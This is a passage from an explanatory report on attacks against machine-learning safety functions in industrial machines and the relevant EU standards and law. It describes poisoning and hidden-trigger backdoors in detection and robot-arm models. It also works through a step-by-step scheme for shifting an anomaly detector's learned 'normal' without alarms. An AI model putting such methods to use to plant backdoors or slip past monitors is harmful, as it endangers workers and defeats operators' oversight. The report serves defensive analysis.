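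Feeding signals from two sensors into one learned model creates a new decision boundary for an attacker to cross. Choi and colleagues cite attacks on lidar and camera data that worked even where vehicles combined several sensors for robustness, and Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on clothing designed to evade detectors that use both visible light and heat. A fixed rule that stops the machine when either sensor indicates a hazard avoids adding that boundary. It has the same trade-off as a trip that acts on either of two transmitters.

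The scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so with a long range it would stop the machine too often in a crowded yard. The owner could set the scanner to stop the machine for anything within 2 metres and use the camera only to slow it earlier for people. That distance allows half a second to react and one metre to brake. If the scanner's range is enough to stop in time, the risk assessment no longer has to rely on the camera model, and nobody has to decide whether the evidence of the model's robustness is good enough for approval.

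## Poisoned training data and tampered updates

In a yard without a laser scanner, people depend on the camera model alone. Premise 6 requires that the model's data and software are those its maker approved. An attacker who can break this premise can change what the model learns or replace the model, without needing anyone to wear patterned clothes.

### Poisoning, hidden triggers, replaced files and drift

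Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the trained model works incorrectly. Someone could add several thousand pictures of people in orange overalls to the camera model's training data, all labeled "no person". The model would then tend to miss anyone in orange overalls, though a tester who checked the model with such overalls would probably notice.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker mislabels only the training pictures that show an unusual mark, such as a yellow square on a wall. The trained model recognises people normally unless a yellow square is in view, so it scores as well as a clean model in a test on 100,000 pictures without the square. Unlike adversarial clothing, which exploits something the model happened to learn badly, a trigger exploits behaviour the attacker taught it.

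An attacker who can write to the camera unit's storage can replace the model file with his own, without needing the training data. This is the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because anyone with a copy of the approved file can compare the two. The comparison doesn't detect poisoning or triggers, because they are already in the approved file.

CISA and its partners use the term "drift" for a model's loss of accuracy when its input data differ from its training data, for example after a change in the production process. Drift involves no attacker, but the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent readings, which gives an attacker a regular opportunity to poison it. Slow poisoning and drift can look the same from the readings alone.

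Premise 6 should therefore be read as also requiring that the data were sound when the maker approved them. Otherwise, a maker could approve a model without knowing that somebody had poisoned its data, and the premise would be true as worded even though the machine was still dangerous.

### The path from sensor to controller

Several organisations usually handle a model and its data before the model runs on a machine:

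| Step | What happens | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and archive | The plant stores readings or pictures | An intruder on the control network, or anyone who can edit the historian |
| Preparation | Engineers export the records and people label them | Staff of a labelling company, or the host of a public dataset |
| Training | The maker trains the model, often starting from another company's | An insider, or the supplier of the starting model |
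| Release | The maker tests, packages and signs the model file | Anyone who controls the build computer or the signing key |
| Update server | Machines or technicians download the file | An intruder on the server or on the connection |
| Controller | The device stores and runs the model | A technician, or an intruder with programming access |

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives examples of the preparation step: an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, imitate the site of a genuine dataset, or bribe a labelling service. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) report in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* that triggers worked in models that find faults in power systems when 10% of the training data was poisoned. An intruder would have trouble changing a tenth of a plant's archive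 unnoticed, but a supplier could easily poison that share of a dataset before delivering it.

An attacker can contaminate training data without meaning to. The intruder at the smaller Polish heat plant explored its network for a week before anyone noticed. If engineers had later trained a detector on that week's traffic as an example of normal operation, it would have learned to treat such exploration as normal.

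### Moving "normal" a little at a time

Suppose an anomaly detector watches the temperature of the vessel's steel. The average is 200 °C, the standard deviation is 2 °C, and the detector raises an alarm if a reading is more than 3 standard deviations, or 6 °C, from the average. At the end of each month it recalculates the average from that month's readings, leaving out any that caused an alarm.

An attacker who can falsify the sensor adds 2 °C to the readings in the first month, 4 °C in the second, and so on. Each month's readings are centred only 1 standard deviation above the average the detector has just learned. About 2% of them would still exceed the limit, so the attacker trims those. No alarm sounds, and after six months the detector's "normal" is 212 °C. This is 6 standard deviations above where it started, twice the shift that would have caused an alarm if made in one step.

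The attacker can now stop falsifying the readings and overheat the steel by 12 °C, and the detector will accept the true temperature. He must do both at the same time, because if he only stopped falsifying, the true reading of 200 °C would be 12 °C below the learned average and cause an alarm.

Averaging over a longer period makes this attack harder. If the detector averaged the previous 24 months, the same attacker would trigger an alarm in the fourth month, when the readings reached 208 °C and the average was only 200.5 °C. The attacker could still succeed by adding less than half a degree a month, but it would take about two years. The detector would also take much longer to adapt to a genuine change.

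A better design also keeps the originally approved average and alerts a person whenever the learned average has moved more than 6 °C from it. That person can check the steel with a separate thermometer to tell whether the vessel is hotter or the reading has been falsified. A fixed temperature trip would also be unaffected by changes in the learned average, because it never relearns its limit.

### Experiments on poisoned detectors

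Early results on this kind of attack conflicted. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a neural network detector that periodically retrained on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector resisted all ten relevant attacks in the dataset, and they suggested that such detectors might be more robust to poisoning than image or malware classifiers.

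Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai successfully poisoned a detector using the same dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). Their attacker falsifies the readings of one water-level sensor, which go to both the controller and the detector. The attacker knows the detector completely and shifts what it treats as normal towards the planned attack, in steps small enough to avoid alarms. When the detector's neural network examined only two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods worked for all seven attacks they tried, with between one and 11 poisoned sequences.

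One attack that makes a tank overflow failed even after 300 rounds when the network examined ten or more readings together and had a tighter alarm threshold. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, also made poisoning harder. On artificial signals, an attack needed eight poisoned sequences against one detector, five against the other, and 62 against both together. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The tests used only recorded data. Larger falsifications often required more poisoned data than the original training set contained, so a real attacker would need undetected access for a long time.

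In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues studied detectors that engineers train once on archived data. They used 449,919 SWaT records of 44 signals, about an eighth of them recorded during attacks, and trained 11 detectors on normal records alone. They then contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal, by adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or by putting small random errors into normal records. The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set.

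The table shows seven of the detectors. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attack records found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | How it judges a record | Attack records missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Neural network that reconstructs 30 records in a row | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
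| Local outlier factor | How isolated it is compared with its neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Neural network that reconstructs one record | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | Whether it lies inside a learned boundary | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal components | How well a few combined quantities describe it | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
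| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Adding just 1% of random attack records cut the LSTM autoencoder's score to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's to about 0.34. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each new record with the few training records most similar to it, so a handful of attack records can make every similar attack look normal. Principal components summarise the whole training set, so adding 1% hardly changes them. The small random errors had little effect on any detector, but an attacker would choose errors more deliberately.

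The size of the drop is uncertain. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so a contaminated training set may contain records from seconds before or after those in the test. That probably exaggerates the harm, since a planted record is rarely such a close copy of a future attack. Other choices could understate the harm. They did not optimise the contamination to defeat a particular detector, and they set each alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which a plant with a compromised archive may not have. The contamination still changed the detectors' ranking, which is a good reason for an owner to test a detector on deliberately contaminated data before buying it.

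### Triggers in robot arms

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, planted backdoors in models that drive two commercial robot arms. They altered only five of the recorded demonstrations the models learned from, a tenth of the total. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the camera's view. The arms completed their tasks in 37 of 40 trials without the object, and did what the attacker wanted, such as dropping a part in mid-lift, in 36 of 40 trials with it.

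The harmful motions stayed within the arms' speed and force limits, so they did not trigger a protective stop. A runtime monitor would also miss such motions unless its limits ruled them out.

Retraining the model on extra clean data barely helped. The attack still worked in three or four trials out of five, and the arm never completed its task with the trigger in view. With a filter that blanks suspicious objects outside the work area, the arm completed its task in all five trials, although Zhang and colleagues also count one of those trials as a successful attack, which seems inconsistent. They acknowledge that the filter would miss a trigger on the workpiece. It would also be hard to use on the mobile machine, because a person can appear anywhere in the picture, so no part is safe to blank.

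### False data behind controllers and limits

Engineers also use recorded data to design ordinary controllers. They send known commands to the plant, record its response and calculate a controller from the results. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker who falsifies the readings during recording can spoil the controller without making the data look any less plausible.

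Let x be the list of readings, u the commands and w the random noise. The plant follows

x(next) = Ax + Bu + w,

where the tables of numbers A and B describe how the plant behaves. The attacker multiplies every list of readings by the same table T. The falsified readings Tx then follow

Tx(next) = (TAT⁻¹)(Tx) + (TB)u + Tw.

The altered readings fit an imaginary plant with matrices TAT⁻¹ and TB just as closely as the true readings fit the real plant, whose matrices are A and B. If T amounts to a rotation when measured relative to the normal noise, the unexplained part of the altered readings, Tw, is exactly as large on that measure as the unexplained part of the true readings, w. The designer's anomaly score therefore doesn't change, and the resulting controller suits the imaginary plant instead of the real one.

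In a simulation, this controller made the real plant unstable, and disturbances eventually grew by a factor of about 2.7 at every step, while the anomaly score stayed near zero. With a comparable amount of falsification, an earlier method made disturbances grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and produced a score of about 22,000. The attacker can leave before anyone installs the controller.

However, the attacker has to know the plant, the noise and the design method. The proof also assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the commands affect the readings. An engineer who knows that more heating raises the pressure may be able to reject data that imply otherwise. Testing the new controller under a runtime monitor would also expose the instability before it did any harm.

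Attackers have already falsified engineering results. Malware called fast16, whose oldest parts date from about 2005, altered the output of two commercial programs that simulate crashes, materials and explosions. The security company SentinelOne first described it publicly in April 2026. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the malware acted only in full-scale simulations of detonations, once the simulated material had reached a density that uranium attains only inside an imploding weapon. It then gradually reduced the reported pressures. Much like a model with a hidden trigger, the programs gave correct answers in other simulations.

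An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer might have got the same wrong answer, because the Fast16 malware spread through the local network. The SentinelOne researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2026) think the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Fast16 altered programs as the computer read them from disk, so comparing the stored files with the vendor's originals on a clean computer would probably have found no differences.

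Nobody has established how well the deception worked. Help Net Security writes that engineers saw no sign of anything wrong. Symantec is less certain, because changing a few outputs makes them inconsistent with others, which an expert might notice. The attackers also added support for an older version of one program after supporting a newer one, which may mean that suspicious users had gone back to the older version. Symantec's doubt seems better founded, since its analysts examined the code and found this possible sign of suspicion.

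The vessel's trip point also depends on a calculation of how fast the pressure can rise. If a falsified simulation halved the true rate, the engineer would set the trip at 17.5 bar instead of 15, too high to protect the vessel if an attacker later took over the controls. Nobody would have tampered with the trip or its transmitters, and every check would confirm that 17.5 bar is the approved value. A hand calculation or a measured heating test at low pressure could reveal the error, but rerunning the same program on the same network might not.

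### What each defence proves

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed them since. The historian could calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, of each day's readings and store it where plant staff cannot edit it. If someone later changed the readings, they would no longer match the hash. A match proves that the archive still contains what the plant recorded, but not that the recorded values were true. Hashing would not expose the slow poisoning of the steel temperature, because those readings were false before the historian received them.

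A maker signs a model by combining the file's fingerprint with a private key, and the camera unit checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so an attacker who takes over one machine cannot sign models for the others, whereas he might if the machines shared an authentication key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the maker's private key released exactly this file, but not that the model is harmless. If somebody added the yellow-square pictures before training, the maker signs a model that contains the trigger.

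Secure boot extends the check to everything the device loads at start-up. Each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it, beginning with code that nobody can rewrite. This proves the device started with signed software, but an attacker may alter the copy in working memory afterwards, as the Triton malware did.

Rollback lets the owner return to an earlier version after a bad update, but it only helps if that version is clean. In the steel-temperature example, last month's detector has learned an average of 210 °C and the one before it 208 °C, so the owner needs the version from before the attack began. Rollback can also help an attacker, who may reinstall an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. Devices can prevent this by rejecting any version number lower than the current one. The maker then has to re-release the clean older model under a higher number, which slows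 recovery in an emergency.

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. For an AI product, it should include the datasets, the starting model and the training software as well as ordinary program libraries. If researchers find that a public dataset was poisoned, the maker can look up which machines run models trained on it. The list does not show whether those components are of good quality, and it can only include what the maker knew about.

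These measures protect the later steps of the path much better than the early ones. For the early steps, the maker can test each new model on pictures that it collected itself and never exposed to the plant's network or the labelling company. This test should catch crude poisoning, like the orange overalls, but would probably miss a trigger.

### The update dilemma

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets anyone on the mobile machine's network take over the camera unit. The maker has a fix within a week, but a new safety approval takes four months. Until then, the owner must either run software that nobody has approved for stopping the machine or leave a known flaw open to attackers.

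The owner may be able to avoid both risks by changing how the machine operates. Unplugging the unit from the network removes the attacker's route. If that isn't possible, a mechanical governor can keep the machine slow enough for its bumper to stop it in time. Either option reduces convenience or production somewhat, but the owner can choose it the same day.

Makers can design systems so that this conflict arises less often. If the network software runs on a separate processor from the model and the brake signal, most security fixes will not change the safety function. When a fix does change the software that runs the model, the maker can repeat the approved tests and compare the outputs. If the outputs are identical, the evidence about the model's accuracy probably still applies, but the maker has to check timing and new faults separately.

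The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid the problem by never updating their products. It covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that, for products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must address vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period.

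Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer who learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a remedy for the vulnerability becomes available, or within one month for an incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that reporting a vulnerability does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to fix it. The duty to fix begins in December 2027.

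Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives an attacker's takeover of the security update channel as an example of a severe incident. The definition also covers incidents that weaken a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions, so poisoning a person detector would probably count, even though a poisoned model contains no malicious code in the usual sense. The 24 hours for reporting start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and by then all the machines that install updates automatically may have the bad version.

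According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's main rules generally apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, but its reporting duties apply regardless of a product's age. A maker who retrains the model in an older machine should therefore check whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

Sources also disagree on how long the duty lasts. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life, while Addleshaw Goddard says this duty ends with the support period. Addleshaw Goddard's account is more specific and draws on the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, so a buyer should assume that updates will end with the support period. The length of that period is therefore as important as the price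 when buying a machine that may run for 20 years.

### The case for freezing models

Freezing a model means that its parameters stay the same after approval until the maker releases and approves another version. The main reason to freeze a model that performs a safety function is that test results apply only to the version somebody tested. If the mobile machine's detector learned from its own pictures every night, the evidence would describe a model that no longer existed by the next morning. Freezing also removes the monthly opportunity for slow poisoning, and a technician can confirm with one comparison that the installed file is the approved one. (A model that keeps learning may also fall under special legal rules for "self-evolving behaviour".)

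The objection to freezing the model is that its surroundings keep changing. The yard may get new lighting, workers may wear different clothing, and researchers may publish a pattern that hides people from this model. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case where the water plant changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one became useless. A frozen model can therefore become dangerous without any attack, and an owner who treats the original approval as permanent may not notice.

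For safety functions, it is better to freeze the model between approved updates. The maker can still collect pictures, test the frozen model on them every few months, and train a replacement when performance falls. Each replacement goes through the full approval, including a comparison with both the first approved version and the latest one. As long as the plant keeps its fixed limits, an anomaly detector that only advises operators can be retrained more often, since a mistake would mean a missed warning.

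## Machine learning inside the safety function: evidence, standards and law

Before anyone can rely on the camera model to stop the mobile machine, someone has to accept the evidence for premises 5 and 6. Signatures, frozen versions and clean test data support much of premise 6. Premise 5 is harder to support because, even without an attacker, showing that a model fails rarely enough takes a very large amount of testing.

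### Three million hours without a failure

At SIL 2 the stop may have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose testers run the machine for T hours and it never misses a person. If dangerous failures occur at a steady rate λ, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10^-6 per hour, the run has to be so long that a machine exactly at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

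T = ln(20) / 10^-6 ≈ 3.0 million hours.

One machine running day and night would need about 342 years. If it misses one person during that time, the total rises to 4.7 million hours, or about 540 years. The figure would be 34 years for SIL 1 and about 3,400 years for SIL 3.

A fleet of 1,000 machines could finish the test in 125 days, provided they all run the same version in conditions like those customers will have. Each machine would also need a driver ready to brake, since nobody has yet approved the model to do it. If the maker releases a new version every three months, the test never finishes, because the fleet collects only 2.2 million hours in that time and the count restarts with each version unless the maker can show that the old hours still apply.

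Testing with recorded pictures is quicker because a computer can run the model on them much faster than the events happened. If one person crosses the machine's path every hour, the limit is one missed person in a million crossings, and the testers need about 3 million recorded crossings. But 3 million recordings of the same 50 workers in one yard are not 3 million independent tests. A model that never recognises a kneeling person would pass if nobody in the recordings knelt.

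### Why the figure does not cover attacks

The miss rate that testers measure is an average over the conditions they tested. If q is the share of crossings that are of a given kind and m is the chance that the model misses a person in a crossing of that kind, the overall chance of a miss is the sum of q × m over all kinds.

Suppose one person in 100 million wears a pattern that the model misses 96% of the time, which adds about 10^-8 to the chance of a miss per crossing, or 1% of the limit. In 3 million crossings, the testers have a 97% chance of never seeing the pattern. An attacker who dresses somebody in it raises its share from one in 100 million to 100%, and the chance of a miss to 96%. The test result was correct and the model has not changed, but the testers had assumed that q would stay the same, and the attacker has changed it.

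A hidden trigger, such as the yellow square, has the same effect if it never appears in the test.

Testers should add known attacks to the test, but the result then applies only to those attacks. The failure figures for the vessel's trip also leave out attacks. However, nobody can list all the pictures that a model will misread, whereas an engineer can list the ways to attack the trip's comparison of pressure with 17.5 bar and block them with a key switch or a separate wire.

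### Keeping learned models out

One response is to bar learned models from performing safety functions. CISA and its partners state that AI such as language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, which supports this response, although a camera model is not a language model. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, that their decisions are difficult to audit, and that current international AI standards are mostly written for office systems.

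IEC 61508 does not ban machine learning, although people sometimes cite it as a ban. Part 3 of the current edition (2010) lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques. It gives no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A designer may still use a technique with that mark, but must justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor. The entry concerns AI that helps a system correct its own faults, so it is weak evidence against other uses, such as a camera that recognises people. The edition also contains no method for specifying or verifying a trained model, which is a bigger obstacle.

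Until recently, other standards simply avoided the problem. *AI at work* (2021), an analysis of technical standards for workplace AI, notes that ISO and IEC's 2020 overview of trustworthy AI dealt with safety-critical functions only by referring to classic ones such as light barriers. (A light barrier stops a machine when something interrupts its beam.)

Excluding machine learning from the vessel's safety function sacrifices almost nothing. A fixed pressure limit is enough, and a model in the trip would add ways to attack it without making the vessel safer. Excluding it from the mobile machine's safety function can hurt people, because no simple device recognises a person several metres away. Suppose machines with human drivers hit somebody once in 100,000 hours. A camera that prevented nine in ten of those accidents would reduce them to one in a million hours, even though it would miss far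 too many people for a safety function at SIL 2.

Supporters of exclusion can accept such a camera as an extra, as long as the risk assessment does not count it as reducing risk. That position is sound if the owner changes nothing else, but not if the owner raises the speed limit or removes a fence because the machine now has a camera.

### A conventional function beside the model

A less strict approach lets the model help protect people, but only alongside a conventional safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which a model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the situation. The safety function is an independent emergency shutdown with a conventional safety controller, and the model has a backup designed without AI.

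The shutdown still works if the model fails, but a wrong prediction could lead someone to walk into gas that has not yet reached the shutdown's sensors.

The laser scanner has the same role on the mobile machine. If the designer relied on both sensors, the camera could also need less testing. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 100 and the target is one missed person in a million crossings. If the misses are independent, the camera can miss up to one person in 10,000 and the two together will still meet the target. Showing that the camera does this well takes about 30,000 crossings, compared with 3 million if it had to meet the target alone.

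That saving assumes that the camera and scanner fail independently and that nobody attacks the camera. If dust or fog causes a tenth of the camera's misses and blinds the scanner at the same time, the pair misses one person in about 100,000, which is ten times the allowed rate. An attack with adversarial clothing eliminates the saving, because the scanner then provides almost all of the protection.

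Wherever an attack is plausible, the designer should therefore require the conventional function to meet the target alone and use the camera only to slow the machine early. This is the best of the approaches for the mobile machine if a scanner with enough range exists, but it cannot be used where no conventional device can do the job.

### Approval on a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The maker of the mobile machine might claim that the stop works in a fenced yard under its normal lighting, at speeds up to 2 metres per second, and for people wearing the clothing the owner issues. The evidence could include recorded crossings, the origin of the training images, tests with known adversarial patterns, the signature on the installed version, and a plan for reporting misses after sale.

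The strongest argument for this approach is that assessors already accept software without a measured failure rate. IEC 61508 relies on specification, review and testing to deal with design errors, and a model's blind spot resembles a design error. On this view, requiring 3 million hours (342 years) of testing holds models to a standard that ordinary software, such as a new trip program, never had to meet.

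Opponents reply that for ordinary software, review replaces most of that testing. An engineer can read the trip's program and trace each line to a requirement, but cannot do this for a model's millions of parameters. Tools that explain a model's decisions might eventually help, but CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether such tools would be adequate in industrial control.

The reply seems right for now. If the assessor cannot usefully review the model, the confidence that review would have added to the safety case has to come from testing, which would again require millions of crossings.

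A safety case handles attackers better than a failure rate does, because it can express some assumptions about them as conditions that a person can check. For example, an assessor can inspect the fence and the procedure for accepting deliveries of work clothes. The case must also state what happens if a trespasser in a patterned jacket climbs over the fence. Certified robustness could support one step of the argument, but only for small changes to the input.

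The best evidence for this approach would be a certificate for a learned model that performs a safety function alone, with its SIL and conditions of use. Such a certificate is hard to find in public, and Sick's camera for mobile machines only gives warnings. If assessors start approving models that work alone, it would be sensible to begin with a SIL 1 function on a slow machine at a closed site. A fleet of 1,000 such machines could collect the required 300,000 hours in less than two weeks.

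### Technology classes and usage levels

The disagreement takes a more technical form in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), the first international document devoted to functional safety and AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

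The report asks the designer to classify a system by how it uses AI and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. There are six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | The camera model applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for wear in the trip's valves and informs a technician |
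| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions | A model writes part of the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A model suggests tests for the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The vessel's optimiser causes more demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An anomaly detector works on a one-way copy of the data |

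The examples are illustrative and do not come from the report. Level D requires the designer to separate the AI sufficiently from the safety function and to control the AI's behaviour. The hydrogen model is at this level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* points out that the classification even allows the model to keep learning while in use, because the shutdown does not depend on the model.

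The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree whose rules an engineer can read might belong to this class. Class II technology needs methods beyond those standards, and engineers can identify them. For class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would be sufficient.

The combination of class and level matters more than either alone. A class III model can be acceptable at level D, because a conventional function reduces the risk, but it has no recognised route to approval at level A1. Supporters of safety cases are in effect placing the camera model in class II, while supporters of exclusion would put it in class III. The classification makes their disagreement clear but does not settle it, because the answer depends on whether the additional methods are good enough. An attacker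 makes class II harder to justify, since methods that work for lighting and weather may not work for patterns designed to defeat them.

Nemko, a certification company, stresses that TR 5469 is a technical report containing guidance, not requirements. TR 5469 also has no table for converting a class or usage level into a SIL. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adopts the identical text as an Indian Standard without adding requirements.

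Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers the same three uses of AI as the report, and designers should apply it together with existing functional safety standards. BSI says the scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. An assessor may need more than that to judge an attack on a camera model.

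ISO/IEC's technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is not finished. According to its project listing, the comment period for the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is published, a maker and an assessor have to agree on their own criteria. Even after publication, following a technical specification does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

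### Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation

EU law does not specify which of these approaches to use, but from 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess six categories of product, listed in Part A of its Annex I. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with built-in systems of this kind. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, confirms that independent assessment is compulsory for all six. For a machine with a built-in learned system, the requirement covers only that system.

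A product category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. Two of those conditions, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods, fit machine learning well.

The law does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only models that keep learning after sale. The text supports this reading where it requires makers to assess hazards that may arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and where it refers to a learning phase. Under this reading, a camera model frozen before sale would be outside Part A.

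The term could also cover any model whose behaviour came from training. The words "using machine learning approaches" fit this reading. So do the reasons for listing the category, since a frozen model is no easier to assess than one that is still learning. But if the legislators had meant every trained model, they could have left out "self-evolving". The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, though the broad one makes more sense as safety policy. A cautious manufacturer will ask for outside assessment under either reading.

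The narrow reading would treat the same person detector differently depending on whether it is sold separately. Part B of the same annex lists protective devices that detect people, and makers can assess those themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standards exist yet for AI under the Machinery Regulation, so a frozen person detector sold separately would probably need an outside assessment for now. If the machine's maker develops the same detector as part of the machine, it is not a separate product and may need no outside assessment.

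Whoever carries out the assessment must apply the duties on corruption described earlier. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. If the state of the art prevents a maker from meeting every objective, the law requires the design to come as close as possible. An assessor therefore has some freedom to approve a model that resists attacks imperfectly, but the law does not define how much imperfection is acceptable.

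### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, would have added more specific requirements. It classifies a safety component as high-risk if the product it belongs to is covered by certain EU laws and needs outside assessment. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section A, but apply to products covered by Section B laws only through those laws.

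The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws, but the final text moves only machinery. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Article 60a lets member states allow such systems to be tested under real-world conditions, which could help makers collect some of the hours required under the statistical argument.

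The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among others.

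Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for adopting the act, but under the Omnibus the act must already apply by then. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission must notify them by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension.

Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity for their high-risk AI systems by following the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act. Those standards are also late, and the legislators give this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

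### The unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until as late as August 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The unions say that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. They also say the change was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work.

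The legislators reply that two overlapping laws would have burdened manufacturers without improving safety, and that the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. They set the 2028 date to avoid a legal gap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than eliminating them, and adds that the result will depend on what the delegated act contains.

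The unions' argument about the delay is less convincing than their argument about the content. The AI Act's rules for AI in products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, including for Section A products. Keeping machinery in Section A would therefore not have protected forklift drivers any earlier unless the legislators had also dropped the postponement. The Machinery Regulation also does more than the unions acknowledge, since from January 2027 it covers corruption, learning phases and records of software interventions.

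But it contains no specific rules on the quality of training data, which is what poisoning attacks corrupt. The Omnibus also supports the unions' point about duplication. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, list three provisions of the AI Act that already let makers combine AI checks with their existing procedures. The move may still simplify compliance for a maker that deals with one law instead of two, but the legislators have not shown that it was necessary for safety.

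The unions also fear a narrower definition of "safety component". Under the new definition, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The forklift's emergency brake clearly qualifies. A warning buzzer is less certain, because the recitals let the provider determine the purpose and exclude systems meant only for "user assistance". The failure criterion may still cover a buzzer that drivers have come to depend on. Courts or the Commission will probably have to decide how far a provider can avoid the rules by the way it describes a system's purpose.

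### What Article 15 still covers

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to turning premises 5 and 6 into legal duties. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components or inputs designed to make a model err.

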